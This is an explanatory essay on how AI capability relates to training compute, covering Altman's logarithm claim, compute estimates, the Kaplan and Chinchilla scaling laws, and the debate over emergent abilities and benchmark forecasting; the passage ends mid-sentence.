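# Training compute, AI capability, and whether the standard for superintelligence keeps moving

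## The claim that capability follows the logarithm of compute

Sam Altman (2025), chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations*, a blog post about the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Many AI developers and forecasters similarly say that each tenfold increase in computing power improves a system by about the same amount.

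Some people also suspect that the standard for calling an AI system "general" or "superintelligent" rises whenever systems improve, so that no system ever quite meets it. This suspicion and the claim about compute both affect any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because the date depends on how fast systems improve and how good they have to be.

Altman names three main resources. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. Data is the text, images and other material it learns from. Inference compute is the computing power the finished model uses when it answers, including any reasoning it produces before the answer. The post contains no measurements to support the claim, and Altman has a stake in it because he uses it, along with a claim about economic value, to argue that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

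### Training, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, had 175 billion of them. During training, the model reads text and predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and a correction procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), by Veronika Samborska, puts the training text of GPT-4, released in 2023, at almost 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the length of the English Wikipedia. Developers call this long first phase pre-training. A second phase, post-training, shapes how the model behaves and, in the "reasoning models" that appeared in September 2024, trains it to work through a problem before answering.

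Loss is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The penalty for each token is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, and large if it gave a low one. Loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly, but it is hard to tell from a model's loss whether the model can draft a contract.

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually with known answers, scored the same way for every model. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models gained 30 percentage points on it in a single year. A logarithm has no upper limit, but a percentage score stops at 100, so the score cannot rise in equal steps forever, even if the underlying ability does.

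### Counting the operations

One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, sets out the usual rule for a language model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and about four to work out the corrections. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros). By the rule above, that corresponds to a single pass over about 15.6 trillion tokens.

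Researchers who know more about the hardware than about the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed reached in practice (typically 30 to 50% in large runs). Training ImageGPT, a 2020 image-generating model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates the total at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

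Two of the resources in Altman's list, training compute and data, overlap. Under the rule for language models, the number of training tokens is a factor in training compute, so data is a separate resource only if he means its quality or variety. Inference compute is separate, but he does not explain how it combines with the rest, for instance whether a tenfold increase in inference compute raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

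### What the logarithm does

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise ten to get that number. The logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying a number by ten always adds one to its logarithm, and doubling it adds about 0.3. Researchers call a factor of ten an order of magnitude (OOM).

Intelligence has no natural unit, so it cannot literally "equal" a logarithm. A more careful version of the claim is:

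capability = a + b × log₁₀(resources)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the scale of measurement, and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Each increase requires more additional compute than the last for the same gain. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 more units, the next step takes 90, and the one after that takes 900.

Epoch AI's figures for some well-known systems illustrate the range. The 2017 Transformer was a translation system whose design underlies today's language models. Grok is the model family of Elon Musk's company xAI.

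| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | 18.8 |
| ImageGPT (2020) | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 21.9 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.6 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 26.7 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 26.7 |

Compute grew about 70-million-fold between the first row and the last, or just under eight tenfold steps on the logarithmic scale. At the speed Our World in Data gives for the Nvidia RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card, one card running at full capacity would need about 450,000 years to do the arithmetic used to train Grok 4.

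Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold increase about every 17 months. Growth was far slower from 1950 to 2010, when the compute used to train AI models doubled only about every two years, according to Our World in Data.

### How far to trust the figures

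Most of these numbers are estimates, and some are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a data page built on Epoch AI's records, Epoch AI has 90% confidence that an estimate labeled "confident" is right within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 figure rests on secondhand reports about hardware and training time, and Epoch AI cites it as an example of a speculative estimate. A factor of 31 is one and a half steps on the logarithmic scale. The estimated gap between GPT-4 and Grok 4 is about 1.4 steps, which is within the margin of error for GPT-4 alone.

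GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, is another awkward case. Epoch AI's list of large models puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's. But in a later article, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million.

The newest closed models may have no compute estimate at all. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings includes data from 2026 but still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the AI Index, reports that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both methods of estimation need those figures. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a review of company disclosures, describes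 the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training compute.

When Epoch AI has no better way to estimate a model's undisclosed training compute, it infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. In trials on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because these estimates assume that scores follow compute, they cannot be used as evidence that scores do. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude them from any study of how the two are related.

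Training compute totals also depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's figures cover the run that produced the model and leave out the experiments before it. If a large model writes training material for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total.

### AGI, superintelligence and the date

*Three Observations* gives a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Altman calls AGI "a weakly defined term", and a footnote adds that his wording does not change the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI therefore had more than one definition in use. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive domains, though the commentator M.G. Siegler describes it more loosely as the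 step beyond AGI. People dispute both terms, including how many fields count as "many" and which humans the system must outperform.

The choice of definition matters a good deal to anyone who wants a date. In *The Intelligence Age*, a post from September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away; 3,000 days from then is late 2032. Suppose that the logarithmic claim is exactly right. The waiting time is then:

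years to wait = (line − present capability) ÷ (gain per tenfold step × steps per year)

On an invented scale, the best system today scores 100 and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. If compute grows by 0.7 tenfold increases a year, the score rises by 7 points a year. It would reach a threshold of 120 in about three years and a threshold of 150 in about seven. If compute grows at half that rate, it would take roughly six and fourteen years. Two people can agree on every measurement and still make forecasts a decade apart because one expects slower growth in compute and sets a higher threshold.

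The line may also move. If people raise it by 4 points a year while systems gain 7, the gap shrinks by only 3 points a year, and systems take nearly seven years to reach the nearer line instead of about three. If people raise it by 7 points a year, the gap stays the same and systems never reach the line.

A system can also do well on one measure and fall short on another. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the institute gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met its "employee standard", although two led its index of general capability.

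### Three claims that people run together

**Loss falls predictably as compute grows.** This claim has the most direct link to scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to the results of training runs. Altman calls these laws "accurate over many orders of magnitude" and cites that accuracy to support his statement about intelligence. But a formula can predict loss very well without showing what a model with that loss will be able to do. Our World in Data gives the example of three-digit addition, which language models did badly until they reached a certain size and then found easy. Some researchers reply that such jumps come mostly from how people score the task, but even if they are right, inferring skill from loss takes a further argument.

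The claim that capability rises by equal steps each time compute is multiplied by the same factor depends on how capability is measured and which resources are counted. Epoch AI finds that compute predicts benchmark scores fairly well within a family of models that share a design and training method, but less well between families. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. GPT-5 is even harder to explain by training compute alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including coding, because OpenAI focused on post-training.

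Altman's claim is somewhat flexible here because it also counts inference compute, which reasoning models use a lot of. But this makes the claim harder to check, since an outsider would need to know all the resources behind each model and how to weigh them against each other, and developers publish little of this information.

The claim that the standard stays fixed is about people, so no training run can confirm or refute it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post, Altman describes how quickly users go from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". But people who want more from AI have moved the goalposts only if they said beforehand what would count as AGI or superintelligence, and then changed their answer because a system had met it.

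## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

Researchers measure loss in nats. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens is about 14% (e⁻²), and at 1.7 nats it is about 18%.

### The 2020 power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The largest training set had 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When compute was spent in the best way, the loss followed a simple formula:

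L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The constant depends on how the text is split into tokens, so it has no fundamental meaning. The exponent sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a cut of about 11%.

A model's design mattered much less than its size. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times as large, trained on about twice as much text.

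### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disputed that advice. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They argued that the 2020 team had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how quickly the corrections to the parameters shrink) for runs of every length. This made training on less text look worse than it was, and it skewed the result towards larger models. Their own formula has separate terms for model size and data:

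L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

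The last two terms together make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

For a single pass over the data, compute is about 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this rule against a more detailed count of the operations and found that the two differed by no more than 10%. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore gets less text. The loss is lowest where αA/Nᵅ equals βB/Dᵝ, because at that point a slightly larger model gains exactly as much as it costs in lost data. If developers keep to this balance as compute grows, the reducible loss is proportional to C^−γ, where

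γ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

Parameters and tokens should then grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text.

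### Checking the constants

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered the losses of 245 models from the colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. They excluded five outliers and refitted the same formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
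| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| γ (calculated from α and β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss for 10× compute | 30% | 34% |

The original constants were wrong for two reasons. The paper printed β as 0.28, and this rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new ones imply about 20, in line with the original team's two other methods. The large change in B matters less than it seems to, because the standard error of B is 1,293.

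With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats. The reducible part is 0.157 nats, 8% of the total. Ten times the compute, divided well between parameters and data, would cut that part by 34% to 0.104 nats. Total loss would fall to about 1.92, a drop of less than 3%. The original constants give a drop of 3.5%.

Both figures are far below the 11% that the 2020 formula predicts, mainly because that formula has no floor, so its exponent has to describe the reducible and irreducible parts of the loss together. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that dropping the floor, E, from the fit makes the exponents look much too small and the fit much worse. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor, fitted to small models, predicted a loss 0.5 nats too low for a model with 12 billion parameters.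 A version with a floor cut the average error from 22% to 6% on one set of models and to 10% on another.

### Power laws and logarithms

Both formulas are power laws, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining loss, and the number of nats removed gets smaller each time. If loss instead fell with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase would remove the same number of nats.

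The two are hard to tell apart when the exponent is small. Suppose a developer starts with a loss of L₀ and increases compute by k tenfold steps. The power law gives

L = L₀ × 10^(−γk) = L₀ × [1 − 2.303γk + (2.303γk)²/2 − …]

If γk is small, the squared and later terms are tiny, so the loss is approximately L₀ × (1 − 2.303γk). This is a straight line in k, the logarithm of the increase in compute. The table compares the power law with this line, first for the 2020 exponent and then for the reducible loss in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Each entry is the share of the starting loss that remains.

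| Tenfold steps | Power law, γ = 0.05 | Straight line | Power law, γ = 0.178 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 88% | 66% | 59% |
| 2 | 79% | 77% | 44% | 18% |
| 3 | 71% | 65% | 29% | below zero |
| 5 | 56% | 42% | 13% | below zero |
| 8 | 40% | 8% | 4% | below zero |

With the 2020 exponent, the line stays close to the curve for two or three steps, and a line drawn through the middle of the data would stay close for longer. On a chart covering a thousandfold range of compute, a reader could easily mistake the power law for a logarithmic decline. The line drawn from the starting point reaches zero after 8.7 steps, where the power law still predicts 37% of the starting loss. For the reducible loss in the Chinchilla fit, the curve bends noticeably after a single step.

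There is one scale on which the relation is exactly logarithmic. Taking logarithms of the Chinchilla result gives

log(L − E) = constant − γ × log C

If equal percentage cuts in reducible loss count as equal steps in capability, every tenfold increase in compute produces the same step for as long as the formula holds. If capability is instead measured in nats, each step is about a third smaller than the one before. Altman did not specify either scale in his claim that intelligence follows the log of resources. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, because even a small decrease near the floor could bring a large practical improvement.

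### What later work confirmed and changed

Later papers have found broadly similar rates of improvement. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a different collection of web text, and its constants imply a 33% cut in reducible loss for each tenfold increase in compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixed γ at 1/6, which implies a 32% cut, and found a close fit to the Chinchilla data with a floor of 1.76. That fit used only seven compute-optimal points, so other exponents near 1/6 would probably fit well too. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports similar exponents for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time.

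The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is less settled. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper differed by up to 15% from those implied by the model designs it listed. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time. The main results also held when they deliberately added fairly large errors to the counts. But these checks only test the data that go into the formula, and all of the fits would be misleading if the formula itself had the wrong mathematical form.

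Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that it does. The Chinchilla formula adds the terms for model size and data separately, which assumes that the benefit of more text does not depend on how large the model is. In two large sets of training runs, Videau and colleagues found that it does depend on this, and that increasing both together helps more than the formula allows. They added one exponent, k:

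L = (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵏ + E

When k is 1, the formula is the same as Chinchilla's. The change matters most for models trained on far too much or too little text for their size. On the team's own runs, the average error for models well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's runs, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas give similar predictions for well-balanced models of moderate size, but at the compute levels of today's largest models, their estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of a hundred.

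### Why loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They hoped someone would find the underlying theory, and there are now several candidates.

One family of theories treats a model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or recalling a capital city. Suppose that the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/kˢ, where s is a little above 1, and that models learn the most useful skills first. A model that has learned n skills still makes errors whenever it needs one of the others, which happens with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/nˢ⁻¹. If the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the reducible loss follows a power law with exponent s − 1. To match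 the fitted value of α, s would have to be about 1.35.

The theory explains the shape of the curve, but researchers can get almost any exponent from it by choosing the value of s. It may also not apply to large language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reproduces the result in a small artificial model, but only under weak superposition, where features overlap little. Large language models may have to represent many more features than they have dimensions, and the paper finds that loss behaves differently in that case.

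Another explanation starts with Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency in most texts is roughly inversely proportional to its rank by frequency. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from this pattern, but its theorems set bounds on the rate of improvement and do not predict the rate for a given model.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and predict an exponent. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the preceding text gets longer. From these two measurements they calculate how fast loss should fall as training data increases, with no constants left to adjust. Their predictions closely match results for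 GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models they trained on two datasets, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. This is better evidence than the skills theory has, because the prediction could easily have failed. However, both datasets are small by current standards, and the theory covers only training limited by data.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a method that seems to make the curve steeper by adding parameters to a model during training. This suggests that the exponent doesn't come entirely from the text. If it did, better training methods could lower the curve but not make it steeper. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the top of the fitted range, ordinary training needed 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss as this method. That factor should grow to 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The trend held in a run at eight times the largest fitted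 compute, but the figure for 10²⁵ is still a long extrapolation.

### Where the formulas stop working

Kaplan and colleagues expected their formula to fail eventually. They advised increasing training data slowly as compute grows, so at some point the formula predicts a lower loss than that amount of data could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 10²⁴ FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten in compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used over 20 times that much compute. At Grok 4's estimated compute, the 2020 formula gives a loss of 1.22 nats, well below the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues suggested as a rough floor for their text.

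The Chinchilla formula has a floor below which loss cannot fall, but nobody knows its exact value. Fits to the Chinchilla data have put it at 1.69, 1.76 and 1.82 nats. A model with a loss of 1.90 could therefore improve by at most 0.21 nats under the lowest estimate and only 0.08 under the highest.

A developer who follows the Chinchilla approach needs far more data as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with one trillion parameters would need 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 292 trillion, about 22 times the amount of text used to train GPT-4. Some sources ran short even in 2022, and Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia more than three times.

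If the supply of new text stops growing, the data term stops shrinking. With the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model trained once on 13 trillion tokens could not reach a loss below about 1.85 nats. Developers can repeat text or have a model paraphrase it, but how much that helps is harder to predict. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula for repeated and paraphrased text to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict the loss of models with up to 600 million, some of them trained on the same text 64 times. The predictions were typically off by about 8%. That is accurate enough to compare ways of training small models, but at Chinchilla's scale an 8% error is as large as the entire reducible loss.

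OpenAI made the best-known successful long-range prediction. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code.

Other predictions have been less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits its original data well but predicts less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted runs grows. Part of the problem is that the trend is curved. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that small, medium and large models in their data gave different slopes.

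Several curves may also fit the data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this difference arose because the standard method had missed the best fit in all four cases. But in an artificial example, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

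This is compatible with OpenAI's success, because the curve is very flat at large scales. Two fits can predict almost the same loss for a given model but give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a slightly lower loss. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a factor of 14 is a difference of about a year and a half, and a factor of 146 is about three years.

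## How falling error turns into test scores

People who use a language model care less about its loss than about how often it gets things right. Benchmarks usually report this as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. As training compute grows, the percentage tends to stay near the level of guessing for a while, climb steeply, and then level off near the top. A logistic curve has this shape:

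score = g + (c − g) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

- x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute.
- g is the floor, the score a model gets by guessing. It is 25% on a test with four options per question, and about zero if the model has to write the answer itself.
- c is the ceiling, which is 100% unless some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.
- m is the midpoint, the value of x at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling.
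- k is the slope, which sets how sharply the score rises.

Test scores follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows, partly because questions differ in difficulty. A tenfold increase in compute does little for a very weak model, since nearly all the questions are still too hard for it, and little for a very strong one, since it already answers most of them correctly. For a model in between, the same increase makes many more questions answerable.

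Researchers can also derive the curve from loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* predicts scores on 17 tasks in two steps. It uses a power law with a floor to predict the model's loss on the correct answers from compute, then a logistic curve to convert that loss into accuracy. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and left out of the fitting, the method predicted an overall score of 38.4%, and the actual score was 38.7%. Over a narrow range, loss is nearly linear in log compute, so accuracy that is logistic in loss is also nearly logistic in log compute.

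If the floor is zero and the ceiling is 100%, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, eᵏ. Altman's claim would then be exactly true if capability meant the logarithm of the odds.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has a single step, guessing doesn't help, and the curve has its midpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP and a slope of 2.2 per order of magnitude. A second task needs ten such steps in a row, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the second task is the chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power.

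| Training compute (FLOP) | Success on one step | Success on ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10% | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10²⁶ | 90% | 35% |
| 10²⁷ | 98.8% | 89% |

Someone who tested only the longer task would see no sign of the ability at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP and then see it appear suddenly at 10²⁶. Testing single steps would have let them predict this. The longer task reaches 50% at about 10²⁶·² FLOP, which is 16 times the compute the single step needs. A model that can notice and fix its own mistakes would do better.

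### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Compute at which scores first rose clearly above chance (FLOP) |
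|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common false answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The two arithmetic rows fit the ten-step example, since longer sums have more places to go wrong and the ability to do them appears later. But the thresholds are approximate. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so some of the suddenness may come from the gap between the models tested.

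GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, and they suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute. Scores that have not yet risen with compute are therefore weak evidence that more compute won't help.

Wei and colleagues knew that scoring might explain part of the pattern. If a model gets credit only for a perfect answer, small improvements in parts of the answer don't raise its score. They measured loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they didn't think scoring explained the whole pattern, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer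 exactly right.

In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that, for a given task and model family, emergence comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Progress looks sudden when answers are scored all-or-nothing, but smooth when the same answers get partial credit. When they scored addition by how much of the digit sequence a model got right, progress looked gradual and predictable, Quanta Magazine reported.

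Some later researchers disagreed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored models at intermediate points in their training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam. They used accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score (the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth). All three measures, including the two that give partial credit, began to improve markedly only once loss had dropped below a certain level.

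A smoother metric may be a worse one. Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must change to make the model's answer correct. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, this measure barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. It was also only weakly related to whether the model got the word right, which is what most people want to know. In practice, a program that is 95% correct may not run at all, so an all-or-nothing score can be the right one even though it hides gradual progress.

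Both sides can now agree that all-or-nothing scoring sometimes makes steady progress look sudden, and that some jumps remain even when the metric is changed. They still disagree about what "emergent" should mean. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under all-or-nothing scoring but gradual on a finer measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

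The more practical claim, that such jumps are unpredictable, has become harder to defend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to get useful information from models that score near zero. Hints of varying strength turn one hard test into a range of easier ones, so even small models can solve some of the problems. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the method predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The test was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and the prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12. This is one benchmark and one family of models, but it is the kind of case in which prediction should have failed according to the 2022 argument.

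### Predicting scores within one training recipe

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted scores directly from compute. The team, at Apple, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. Three quarters of the text came from the web, and the rest was code and mathematics. With the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20, scores on 12 benchmarks followed

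−log Q = A ÷ C^α

where C is training compute, Q is the score (rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero), and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Plotted against log compute, this is an S-shaped curve, but it isn't a logistic one. It is steepest at 37% and leaves the floor more abruptly than it approaches the ceiling. The formula also handles long tasks neatly. If one step follows it, ten independent steps in a row follow it too, with the same α and an A ten times as large.

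The team fitted the formula to training runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out results less than 5 points above chance. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across the 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a science quiz, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6.

In a separate comparison of methods, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-stage method, which predicts loss first and then the score from loss, were off by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to mistakes in the first stage carrying over into the second. The small error in the 17-task forecast suggests that the two-stage method can also work well, at least for an average over many tasks, where some errors cancel out.

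The study also bears on how inference compute combines with training compute, which Altman left open. On HumanEval, a coding test, the researchers let models try each problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt passed. The negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. How much extra attempts helped therefore depended on training compute, so no fixed rate of substitution between the two would describe these results.

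These results cover only one training recipe at a modest scale. The largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4, and the models had no post-training. Krajewski and colleagues also repeated the experiment using only C4 web text. The formula still fitted eight general tasks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance however much compute the models used.

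### Equal loss without equal ability

The mix of training text can affect test scores even when models train on the same sources. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design on the same web text, code and mathematics, but in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The researchers concluded that no single function of compute could predict such scores.

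Predicting benchmark scores from loss instead of compute still left some differences unexplained. Among openly available models, those with the same average loss on a set of test texts could have different scores on MMLU and BBH. The average gives every token equal weight, so a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting common phrases without getting better at reasoning.

Their solution was to train a small scoring layer, on top of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, to set how much each token in 550 sample texts counts towards a given ability. They then converted the weighted loss into a predicted score using a logistic curve whose minimum is the score expected from guessing. They used more than 50 models from several developers, fitted the method mainly to the smaller ones, and tested it on larger ones of roughly 20 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the square root of each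 mean squared error, which is roughly the typical error in percentage points.

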